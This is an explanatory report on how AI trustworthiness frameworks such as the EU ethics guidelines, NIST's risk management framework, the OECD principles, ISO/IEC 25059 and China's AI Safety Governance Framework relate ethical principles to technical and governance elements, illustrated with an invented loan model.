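# How AI trustworthiness frameworks separate principles from technical elements

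## What is an AI trustworthiness framework?

An AI trustworthiness framework is a document that sets out the qualities an AI system, and the organisation behind it, should have before people have good reason to rely on the system. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academics have written many of them since the late 2010s. Two of the best known are an expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines for the European Commission and the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Such frameworks help developers plan their work and auditors examine it. Legislators have also drawn on them. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the 2019 guidelines as the backbone of the approach to trustworthiness in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

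*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds that most AI trustworthiness frameworks contain a set of characteristics that a trustworthy system should have, the ethical principles that justify them, and the actions that people who build, deploy or use the system should take. The top level states the principles in terms that legislators could debate. The lower level contains properties that engineers can build into a system and test. A system can pass every test and still violate a principle if someone chose the wrong tests, so it matters how a framework translates its principles into testable properties.

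### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that one party has towards another, and trustworthiness is the property of the second party that makes this trust well placed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes the two while noting that, ideally, they coincide. In practice they often do not, and Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, gives the example of the "Tinder Swindler", the con man of a Netflix documentary, whom people trusted although he was not trustworthy. People may also withhold trust from a sound system because its behaviour is opaque to them, as *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) points out.

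Researchers who want to measure an AI system's trustworthiness can easily end up measuring users' trust in it instead. A questionnaire about users' confidence measures how they perceive the system, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that such perceptions may be wrong. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the field conflates trust with trustworthiness. Some papers used rating scales or recorded whether people followed the system's advice. Others used technical metrics such as precision, and the relation between the two kinds of measure remained underdeveloped. In 34 of the 43 papers, the review found no explicit verification or validation, meaning no check against objective evidence that a system had the property in question, either in controlled tests or under real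 conditions of use.

A more basic objection is that a machine is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy. Most philosophers accept that trusting people means relying on both their competence and their willingness to do what they are trusted to do, which leaves the person who trusts them open to betrayal. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray them. For this reason, one member of the European expert group called the guiding idea of his own group's guidelines "conceptual nonsense" in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Stix has a related worry that calling a plane trustworthy could shift responsibility onto the machine from the people and institutions that tested it. Passengers rely on the tests the plane has passed, and if they trust anyone, they trust those who did the testing.

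One way to define trustworthy AI is to give "trustworthy" a narrower meaning for machines than for people. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses a definition by Jacovi and colleagues, on which an AI system is trustworthy if it can fulfil explicit commitments set beforehand, which they call contracts. The contracts vary with the use, so a degree of accuracy that suffices for one system may be too low for another. The other way is to consider the people behind the system as well. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) starts from research on organisations, where the classic grounds for trusting someone are ability in a specific domain, benevolence towards the truster, and integrity, which means keeping to principles the truster accepts. One can test a software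 system's ability, but benevolence and integrity look much more like facts about the company that runs it.

The objection therefore has limited force, as long as "trustworthiness" covers both the system and the people responsible for it. This report uses the term to mean the degree to which they deserve to be relied on, whether or not anyone actually trusts them.

### From a principle down to a number

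Five terms describe the levels of a framework, from principles at the top to metrics at the bottom. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) mentions an experiment in which researchers added graffiti to a stop sign and an image classifier no longer recognised it. A car that relied on such a classifier could drive through a junction without stopping. The table applies the five terms to this case.

| Term | Meaning | In the road-sign case |
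|---|---|---|
| Principle | A high-level statement of what AI should respect or achieve, which names no test | Prevention of harm |
| Requirement | A middle-level demand that follows from a principle | Technical robustness and safety |
| Technical element | A property or mechanism of the system itself that engineers can build and examine | Resistance to altered inputs |
| Governance element | A duty on an organisation, which nobody could read off the model | Keeping the test records, and naming the person who withdraws the classifier if it fails |
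| Metric | A defined procedure that gives a number for a technical element | The share of signs that the classifier names correctly after a specified alteration to each photograph |

Suppose the metric comes out at 91 per cent (an invented figure). Someone made a choice at each step from the principle to that number. Robustness is only one part of preventing harm, and handling altered inputs is only one part of robustness. Someone also had to choose how to alter the inputs. Wing suggests that for some vision tasks it is more interesting to rotate or darken the image than to change arbitrary pixels. The right choice also depends on the system's job. She observes that a system that identifies cars on the road should ignore a dent in the door, while one that does quality control in a car factory should not. Someone still has to decide whether 91 per cent is high enough.

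The governance element complements the technical one. Testing cannot show whether the manufacturer has given anyone the authority to withdraw the classifier, and a manufacturer with excellent procedures may still have a poor classifier.

Frameworks use different labels. NIST calls the table's requirements "characteristics", while *Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (2023) uses "principles", "dimensions" and "properties". In that paper, harm prevention leads to robustness and reliability, which lead to adjectives such as accurate, consistent and predictable. These are one step short of a metric, and some principles may never lead to one. Wing notes that researchers have not yet formalised transparency or ethics, and perhaps cannot, and that formal proof about an AI system can only cover what has been formalised.

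### The engineering ancestry: dependability

Much of the vocabulary on the lower level is older than modern AI. It comes from dependability engineering, the study of how to build computers that people can safely depend on. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell recount that the first electronic computers, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, had unreliable components. Their builders compensated with error-correcting codes, duplicate units that checked each other and triplicate units that voted. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell trace the underlying idea to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, in an article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same computation to separate human computers who would use different methods.

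A joint committee of two professional bodies began to put the terminology in order in 1980. A 1992 book brought deliberate attacks into the scheme alongside accidents. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out the definitions at length. Dependability, in their original formulation, is the ability to deliver service that can "justifiably be trusted". It has several attributes:

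- availability: the system is ready to give correct service;
- reliability: it goes on giving correct service;
- safety: it has no catastrophic consequences for its users or surroundings;
- integrity: nobody and nothing alters it improperly;
- maintainability: people can repair and modify it.

Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability for authorised users. Robustness, a more specialised attribute, is dependability despite external faults, such as erroneous inputs.

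The taxonomy also separates three things that people tend to call bugs. A fault is a cause, such as a wrong line of code, and may lie dormant for years. Once active, it produces an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. A failure occurs only if the error reaches the users. This distinction lets engineers intervene in several places, by preventing faults, removing them, tolerating them while the service continues, or forecasting how many remain.

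This tradition treats every attribute as a matter of degree. Faults are unavoidable, so no system is totally safe or secure. Avižienis and his co-authors therefore also define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Engineers can then set a numerical target. *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, cites a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ as a design target in avionics. The attributes can also conflict. For example, an emergency stop makes a machine safer but less available.

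The 2004 paper says that a service can fail by departing from its specification, but also by meeting a specification that does not properly describe what the system is for. Its taxonomy gives little guidance on what a specification should contain when the people it affects disagree, or on who decides what counts as "acceptable". The paper also defines trust as accepted dependence, and adds that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling when one party has no alternative. Someone who needs a loan and finds that every bank uses a scoring model is in roughly that position.

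### The ethical ancestry: statements of principle

The upper level comes mainly from ethics statements published between 2016 and 2019. A conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, produced the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Stix counts 5,720 signatories, including 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI followed in 2018. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) notes that the declaration's drafters hoped their principles would lay a foundation for social trust in AI. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) adds the AI4People initiative and a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Fairness, human autonomy and accountability in its broad sense entered the frameworks through these statements.

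These statements addressed a kind of harm that is hard to describe in engineering terms. Wing cites recruiting tools that were biased against women and risk assessment tools in US courts that were biased against black people. Such a recruiting tool may run without interruption, withstand every attack, and accurately reproduce the past hiring decisions in its data, including their bias. In dependability terms, one could only call this correct service or blame the specification. Explaining what is wrong with it requires an idea of fairness from outside that vocabulary.

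The kind of AI that the statements were meant to encourage had several competing names. Stix reviews "ethical AI", "AI for good", "beneficial AI" and "responsible AI", and finds them all somewhat open to interpretation. Some readers took "ethical AI" to mean a machine that is itself a moral agent. "Responsible AI" referred more to the developers than to their products.

### How the two met in "trustworthy AI"

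Engineers used the word "trustworthy" for computer systems before it was applied to AI. Wing traces the term from *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report of the US National Academies, through Bill Gates's January 2002 memo to Microsoft on "Trustworthy Computing". After two decades of research, it had come to stand for reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. She argues that AI lengthens this list of computing properties. Her additions include accuracy and robustness, as well as ethical concerns such as fairness, accountability and transparency.

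The European Commission set up its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Smuha, who coordinated the group, explains that its members wanted to avoid another list of principles that companies could endorse without doing anything. They had to work out what concrete steps a developer should take to ensure, say, human autonomy. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) defines trustworthy AI as having an "ethical purpose" and being technically robust and reliable. The draft includes the technical component because people with good intentions who lack technical mastery can still do harm. The group received more than 500 comments on the draft. The final text of April 2019, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises, has three components: trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust.

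Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, directly identify the robust component of trustworthy AI with trustworthy computing and the older notion of dependability. The term "trustworthy AI" therefore joined two bodies of work that had developed separately and sometimes used the same word for different things. Avižienis and his co-authors treat accountability as a security attribute, meaning that the system reliably records the identity of whoever performed an operation. Wing uses the word for the question of who or what is responsible for the outcome. A log file can record who performed an operation without settling who is responsible for the outcome, so accountability in Avižienis's sense is a technical element, while in Wing's sense it is largely a matter of governance.

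The division between principles and technical elements is still visible in research on trustworthiness. Of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and his co-authors reviewed, 21 mentioned transparency as a dimension of trustworthiness, and 12 each mentioned accountability and explainability. Robustness and security appeared in four each, safety and reliability in three. Some tilt is to be expected, because one of the two conferences covered by the review has fairness, accountability and transparency in its name. The reviewers also describe computer science as leaning towards robustness, performance on unfamiliar data and interpretability, often at the expense of social aspects.

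### A running example: the loan model

We can compare the ideas using one invented example. A lender uses a model to score 1,000 loan applicants and approves those who score above a cut-off. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 480 would repay, and group B has 400, of whom 240 would repay. The groups might be men and women, or older and younger people; the choice doesn't affect the comparison. The example assumes we know who would repay, but a real lender finds this out only for the people it lends to.

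Some questions about this model are questions of principle, and nobody can answer them by examining the model:

- May the lender leave such decisions to a model at all, and must a person be able to overrule it?
- The two groups repay at different rates. Does fairness then consist in approving the same share of each, in giving the same chance to everyone who would repay, or in something else?
- Is it worse to refuse a person who would have repaid than to lend to one who will not, and if so, how much worse?
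- What explanation does the lender owe to someone it turns down?

Others are technical, and people with quite different values should get the same answers to them:

- How many of the 480 good payers in group A does the model approve, and how many of the 240 in group B?
- Does a decision flip when an applicant's stated income changes by a trivial amount?
- Could an outsider with access to the model work out what a particular person wrote on the form?
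- Is the model as accurate on next year's applicants as on this year's?

There are also governance questions, such as who at the lender reads complaints and can reverse a refusal. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2024) treats the chance to contest a decision as the procedural part of fairness, and no statistic about the 1,000 scores would show whether applicants have that chance.

Principles and technical elements can't always be separated cleanly. Suppose a test shows that a small change in stated income flips a lender's decision for some applicants. Counting those applicants is a technical task, but whether there are too many depends on how much a wrongful refusal harms the person refused. Wing gives the example of giving up some accuracy to deploy a fairer model. That choice is one of principle, but the lender can hardly make it sensibly until someone has measured how much accuracy would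 be lost and which applicants would be worse off.

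## How do the main frameworks separate principles from technical elements?

Most of the well-known frameworks distinguish what AI should respect from what a system must be able to do. They divide the two differently, and several use the same word for both a principle and a technical element. This section starts with the EU guidelines because they have the most levels.

### Starting from principles

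The EU expert group named lawfulness, ethics and robustness as the three components of trustworthy AI, but it assumed lawfulness and wrote about the other two. It derived four ethical principles from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and Charter: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means being open about what a system does and what it is for and, as far as possible, explaining its decisions to the people they affect.

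The four principles do not include tests. Seven requirements sit below them, and the European Commission summarises each in a few sentences. The group linked every requirement to at least one principle, as the table shows. The two right-hand columns separate technical from governance elements, a distinction the group did not use to sort its requirements.

| Requirement | Principle behind it | What engineers can examine | What an organisation must arrange |
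|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy | Whether an operator can override or stop the system | A person with the authority to do so |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Accuracy, reliability, reproducibility, resistance to attack | A fallback plan, and people who can carry it out |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Whether outputs reveal personal data; the quality of the data | Rules on who may use the data |
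| Transparency | Explicability | Whether records allow someone to trace an output; explanations of outputs | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Error rates in different groups; access for disabled users | Consulting the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | Energy use | A review of wider social effects |
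| Accountability | Fairness | Whether auditors can inspect the algorithm and its data | Redress for people the system has harmed |

Every row has an entry in both columns, so the requirements form a middle level that mixes principles with technical elements. Technical robustness and safety is the closest to a plain list of technical elements, and societal and environmental well-being is the furthest. An engineer can measure how much electricity a model uses, but can't determine by examining the model whether it benefits future generations, whom the Commission's summary explicitly includes.

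Oversight shows how closely the two kinds of element can depend on each other. The guidelines describe several arrangements, including "human-in-the-loop", where a person can intervene in every decision, and "human-on-the-loop", where a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in when necessary. Under "human-in-command", people control whether and when to use the system. Intervening in every decision requires a function in the software, while deciding not to use the system requires a manager with the authority to make that decision.

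The group did separate the technical from the non-technical when it came to methods, meaning the ways of meeting the requirements. Its technical methods include:

- building rules into the system's architecture, such as a list of things it must never do;
- designing for privacy, security or other values from the outset;
- methods for explaining outputs;
- testing and validation;
- indicators of the quality of the service.

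The non-technical methods include regulation, codes of conduct, standards, certification, internal governance, education, consultation with those affected, and diverse design teams. Technical and non-technical methods are different ways to meet the same requirements, and most requirements need both. For example, an explanation method may show why a loan was refused, but this helps the applicant little if nobody has trained the clerk to understand the explanation.

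The lowest level of the EU scheme is a list of questions. According to the European Commission, organisations tested a first version between 26 June and 1 December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. The group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020 as a checklist for developers and deployers to fill in themselves. It includes questions about accuracy, for example, but no metric or required level of accuracy.

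The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has a flatter scheme. Its members adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019 and updated them in May 2024. Alongside five recommendations to governments, the text contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
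- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The OECD text treats human rights and robustness alike as principles, while the EU group calls robustness a requirement. The OECD may put them on the same level because its text is an agreement between governments, each of which can work out the details in its own way. The text gives developers less guidance on what to test than the EU guidelines do.

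The 2024 update also shows that the classification can change while the technology stays the same. The 2019 principle on robustness, security and safety included traceability (the ability to reconstruct which data and decisions led to an output) and systematic risk management. The OECD countries moved both to the principle on accountability. An engineer would keep the same logs under either version, but their purpose has changed from showing that a system is safe to showing who is answerable for it.

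### Starting from the system

NIST has no level of principles above its characteristics. The executive summary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) does mention human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability as core concepts of responsible AI, but NIST does not derive the characteristics from them one by one. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that defines the characteristics, lists seven. A trustworthy system is:

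- valid and reliable in its intended use;
- safe for people and their surroundings;
- secure against attack, and resilient when something unexpected happens;
- transparent, with someone accountable for it;
- explainable and interpretable to the people who run or use it;
- protective of privacy;
- fair, in that people keep harmful bias under control.

In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics, because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box at the side, because it relates to all the others. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The lender from the running example would therefore need evidence that its scores predict repayment among its own applicants. Without that evidence, good security and clear explanations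 would not make the model trustworthy. NIST considers a system undesirable if it is accurate but opaque, or transparent but inaccurate.

This base is not entirely neutral, because a model is valid only for a particular use, and someone has to choose that use. A score may be valid for predicting whether people will repay a loan but not for deciding whether they would make good tenants. NIST makes everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate tool for the purpose, but it does not include that judgement in its definition of validity.

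NIST takes most of its definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish joint standards on information technology. Their 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TS 5723, includes these:

- **Reliability:** performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.
- **Accuracy:** closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true.
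- **Robustness:** maintaining a level of performance under a variety of circumstances.
- **Safety:** not leading, under defined conditions, to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment.

The definitions leave the user to decide what the system is "required" to do, which conditions are "given", and which circumstances belong to the "variety". A standards body can therefore define technical terms without settling questions of value, and two companies can apply the same definition of robustness but test for entirely different things.

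NIST sometimes includes part of a principle in a technical definition, as it does with harm prevention in its definition of robustness. It adds to the ISO/IEC definition that a system in an unexpected setting should also perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people. Under the original definition, a loan model is robust if its error rate stays the same during a recession. With NIST's addition, its robustness also depends on whom the errors harm and how badly.

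The second half of the framework describes what organisations should do, grouped into four functions. Under "govern", which applies at every stage, an organisation sets its policies and responsibilities. Under "map" it establishes the context and risks of a particular system, under "measure" it assesses those risks, and under "manage" it deals with them in order of priority. The measure function covers each of the characteristics, but NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. The division between characteristics of the system and functions of the organisation is only a rough one, because NIST calls all seven characteristics "socio-technical", meaning that they depend on people and institutions as well as on the software.

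NIST and the EU group also differ on how to handle conflicts between the elements. NIST gives the example of privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can then affect decisions about fairness. As with Wing's trade-off between accuracy and fairness, measurement does not settle the choice, which for NIST depends on the values at stake in the context. The EU group's guidelines go further and call for the developer not to proceed with the system in that form if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off. Neither text offers a procedure for deciding what is acceptable.

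ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, adapts a general software quality model to AI. The model divides a product's quality into characteristics, and these into sub-characteristics that engineers can try to measure. The standard places robustness under reliability, and transparency under both usability and user satisfaction. Under security, it adds "intervenability", which means that an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. Ethical concerns are mostly in a single sub-characteristic, "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which belongs to freedom from risk.

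The ISO/IEC model reverses the EU scheme by starting with software quality and making ethics one branch among many, whereas the EU group starts with ethics and reaches robustness two levels down. The model also inherits older meanings of terms. In the general software model, accountability is a sub-characteristic of security, as it was for Avižienis and his co-authors, and means a record of who did what. Fairness has no branch of its own, so an engineer who worked only from the headings could easily miss it.

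### Which version of the NIST framework is current?

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is still at version 1.0 in December 2026. Its overview page gives the release date as 26 January 2023. Use of the framework is voluntary.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* of 23 July 2025 called on NIST to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST states on its website that it is working on this revision, but it had not released a new version by early December 2026. In the meantime, it has continued to build on version 1.0. It had already published a profile in July 2024 that applies the framework to the particular risks of generative AI, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure such as power and water supply.

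The request concerns the value-laden parts of the framework much more than the technical ones. NIST doesn't mention any of the three subjects in its passages on accuracy, robustness and security. The passage on fairness is more likely to change, because NIST explains fairness in terms of "equality and equity" and describes systemic bias in organisations and society. Its advice to seek more diverse input from interested parties might also change. A revision could therefore change what organisations look for when they assess a system without changing any technical definition.

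The OECD countries, including the United States, had gone the other way in May 2024, when they added language on misinformation to their principles.

### Starting from risks

China's framework also has principles and technical measures, but it connects them through a list of risks. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the new version keeps the four parts of the 2024 edition: governance principles, safety risks, technical measures and safety guidelines.

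The principles differ in kind from the EU's. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, an overview by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, lists four: inclusiveness with prudence, agile governance based on risk, the integration of technology and management, and open cooperation. These describe how regulators and companies should govern, whereas the EU's "respect for human autonomy" describes what a person affected by an AI system is entitled to.

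Version 2.0 comes somewhat closer to the other frameworks. It adds a governance principle on trustworthy applications and on preventing the loss of control over AI (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It also adds an appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI". Loss of control comes first in the appendix too (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). None of the EU's seven requirements has loss of control as its heading, although human oversight covers part of it.

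The risks come in three classes. SESEC describes them as follows:

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flaws in algorithms or poor data security.
- Application risks come from the way people use it.
- Derivative risks, a class added in version 2.0, are the wider effects of using AI on a large scale, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies, and threats to education.

TC260 also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it.

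The core of China's AI Safety Governance Framework pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. These countermeasures include better explainability, watermarks on generated content, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). The governance measures include legislation, ethics review and traceability.

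This pairing helps engineers because the Chinese framework names a countermeasure next to the risk, whereas engineers using the EU guidelines have to work out which technical elements would serve "prevention of harm". It works best for inherent risks. Adversarial training is a plausible answer to a model that fails on altered inputs, but there is no comparable technical answer to lost jobs. The framework also gives no countermeasure for a harm that TC260 left off the list, though someone could still object to that harm under a broad principle.

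Some problems also fall into both classes. Asia Growth Partners places bias and discrimination among the inherent risks, and SESEC mentions the amplification of bias among the derivative ones. A loan model may be biased because of its training data, and an industry's use of similar models may shut the same people out of credit everywhere. Separating the two is reasonable because a test of one model could detect the bias in its scores but not the combined effect of the industry's models.

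### Two explicit attempts to draw the line

IBM uses different names for the two levels, with three "principles" above five "pillars". The principles are that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that technology must be transparent and explainable. The pillars are explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. IBM researchers have published open-source software for several of the pillars, including AI Fairness 360, which computes measures of bias, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which tests models by attacking them. The pillars are therefore close to technical elements in the sense used here.

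IBM's two levels fit together loosely, though. Explainability and transparency are pillars, but they also make up one of the principles. The principle on ownership of data is mainly a promise to IBM's business customers, and the privacy pillar covers only part of it. A developer using the EU scheme can trace a requirement to the principle it serves, but IBM's fairness pillar has no corresponding principle. It has tools for measuring bias, but the three principles don't establish which kind of fairness the tools should measure, or why.

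Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, proposed a different line, which runs between the principles themselves. They work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and they used the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles as a close enough stand-in for the nearly one hundred sets that organisations had issued by then. They divided the eight into two groups:

- **Software qualities:** human, social and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety.
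- **Governance issues:** transparency and explainability; contestability, meaning a timely process for challenging a decision; accountability.

The reasoning comes from software engineering. Engineers distinguish what a program does from how well it does it, which they call its non-functional properties. Reliability and security are familiar examples, and both have established design patterns and tests. Zhu and colleagues argue that developers can handle fairness or privacy in a similar way, by stating them as requirements at the start and checking them later. Some of these checks yield a number, and others compare the developers' work with good practice. The researchers call the governance principles "meta-level" and see them as largely designed to increase people's confidence in the system.

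The division works well in clear cases for the loan model. It treats equal approval rates for good payers in groups A and B as a software quality, and a rejected applicant's ability to challenge the refusal as a matter of governance.

The division fits some principles less well. For wellbeing, Zhu and colleagues would check whether developers captured stakeholders' requirements accurately and completely, and whether they consulted people before making trade-offs. Inspecting the software wouldn't show whether the developers had done these things. Explainability has the opposite problem, because it is in the governance group but the program often produces the explanation. The researchers partly allow for this by accepting that a governance principle may require a function from either the software or the organisation that provides it.

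Zhu and colleagues also distinguish between product and process, which may be the more useful of their two distinctions. For each principle, they ask what the product can contribute through its code, data and design, and what the development process and the people in it can contribute. This avoids having to assign wellbeing or explainability wholly to one side. It also addresses their criticism that earlier research concentrated on the few properties that mathematicians can define, such as certain kinds of fairness and privacy, and neglected the rest.

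They also argue that product tests could never be enough, because nobody can completely specify the goals and constraints of a system that solves problems autonomously. They call a complete specification impossible, "not simply hard". This seems too strong for a loan model with a dozen inputs, but much more plausible for a general-purpose assistant. They recommend continuing to validate and monitor a system after its release.

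### Where each framework puts the same seven elements

The table compares the six frameworks. "Part of" means that the element comes under a broader heading.

| Element | EU guidelines (2019) | NIST (2023) | OECD (2024) | ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | China 2.0 (2025) | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Requirement, with data governance | Characteristic | Part of the principle on rights | Part of ethical risk mitigation; confidentiality is part of security | Inherent risk, under data | Pillar |
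| Safety | Requirement, with robustness | Characteristic | Principle, with robustness and security | Part of freedom from risk | Aim of the whole framework | No place of its own |
| Security | Part of robustness and safety | Characteristic, with resilience | Principle, with robustness and safety | Characteristic | Aim of the whole framework | Part of robustness |
| Transparency | Requirement | Characteristic, with accountability | Principle, with explainability | Part of usability and of satisfaction | Inherent risk, as poor explainability | Principle and pillar |
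| Robustness | Component and requirement | Part of "valid and reliable" | Principle, with security and safety | Part of reliability | Inherent risk | Pillar |
| Fairness | Principle and requirement | Characteristic | Part of the principle on rights | Part of ethical risk mitigation | Inherent and derivative risk, as bias | Pillar |
| Causality | No place of its own | No place of its own | No place of its own | No place of its own | No place of its own | No place of its own |

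All six frameworks agree only on the bottom row. Some researchers count causality as a technical element, mainly because a model that has learned only correlations may fail when conditions change, but no major framework has adopted it as a heading.

The frameworks disagree most clearly about where security belongs. The EU guidelines include resistance to attack in technical robustness and safety. NIST puts robustness under "valid and reliable" and treats it as much the same as generalisability. It has a separate characteristic for security and resilience, and lists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, as a security concern. The Australian principles group security with privacy.

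If a classifier fails to recognise a stop sign because of graffiti, the EU group counts this as a robustness failure, whether or not the graffiti was meant to fool cars. Under NIST's headings, it is a robustness failure if the graffiti was ordinary vandalism and a security failure if someone painted it to fool cars. The car drives through the junction in either case, which favours a single heading. The argument for separate headings is that defending against an opponent who adapts to each countermeasure is a different job from coping with dirt and bad weather, and often a different team does it. NIST does not regard the boundary as sharp, and notes that resilience is related to robustness.

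English versions of the Chinese framework translate *anquan* in its title as "safety", but the word also means "security". Readers of the translation may therefore think the framework is mainly about accidents, although a cybersecurity committee wrote it.

Fairness raises a more serious problem, because the EU guidelines use the word on two levels. As a principle, fairness covers the just distribution of benefits and costs, as well as people's ability to contest decisions. As part of a requirement, it mostly means avoiding unfair bias and making systems accessible. A developer who has reduced bias might call the system "fair" and seem to have satisfied the principle as well. NIST warns against this inference, giving the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

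Frameworks also differ on whether to group transparency with explainability. The OECD and the Australian government pair them, and the EU group makes explainability a part of transparency. NIST separates them. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how it reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it did so and what the output means for the user. A lender that publishes its data sources and keeps full records could therefore do well on NIST's transparency but still be unable to tell a rejected applicant how the model reached its decision.

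NIST publishes "crosswalks", which match its terms with those of other frameworks. They help companies that have to work with several frameworks, but the same term can differ in scope from one framework to another. For example, if a US supplier tells a European customer that it has tested a model for robustness in NIST's sense, it may have tested the model on new kinds of input but not against attacks. The customer would learn more by asking which inputs the supplier changed, and how.

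## Where do the principles come from, and can they guide anyone?

The principles at the top of most AI frameworks closely resemble those of medical ethics. Doctors and ethics committees commonly work with four: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy (letting people make their own decisions) and justice. The four have no universally accepted ranking. Practitioners have to work out what each requires in a particular case and balance them where they conflict.

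Medicine arrived at these principles partly through its failures, as Mittelstadt (2019) recounts in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, emphasised a paternalistic duty to maximise benefits to patients and minimise harms. The crimes of Nazi doctors led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. In the United States, abuses such as the Tuskegee Syphilis Study, in which researchers withheld treatment from Black men, led to a national law on research in 1974 and a statement of research ethics, the Belmont Report, in 1978. Over this period the profession came to value patients' autonomy much more.

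### The fifth principle

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, examined how well the four medical principles fit AI. They compared 47 principles from six prominent statements, including the Asilomar principles and the Montréal Declaration. The medical principles covered much of this material, but not the repeated demands that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. They therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

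For the loan model, the five principles raise questions such as these:

- **Beneficence:** Does the model help people get credit that they can afford?
- **Non-maleficence:** Does it expose applicants' data, or saddle people with debts they can't repay?
- **Autonomy:** Can an applicant ask for a person to decide instead?
- **Justice:** How does it treat group A compared with group B?
- **Explicability:** How does it arrive at a score, and who answers for the result?

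Floridi and Cowls argue that explicability makes the other four principles possible. Nobody can judge whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does, and people can't sensibly decide whether to delegate a decision without knowing how the system would make it. But if explicability matters only as a means, the other four already require it, which is a reason to doubt that it is a separate principle. Many people would think, though, that a rejected applicant is owed an explanation even if it changes nothing. If so, explicability has some value of its own. It also combines intelligibility, which depends largely on the model, with accountability, which depends on the organisation, so a developer who makes a model easier to interpret has dealt with only half of the principle.

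All five principles also appear in three documents outside the original six: the AI4People report, the EU guidelines and the OECD principles. This agreement is partly the result of borrowing, so it is weaker confirmation than three independent documents would provide. Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the EU expert group. He and Cowls also report that the EU guidelines largely adopted their framework and then influenced the OECD.

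Others have adapted the medical list differently. The EU group's four principles don't include a separate one for beneficence. In *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, Hogenhout (2021) groups the principles under beneficence, non-maleficence, accountability and justice, with no separate heading for autonomy.

### What the surveys of guidelines found

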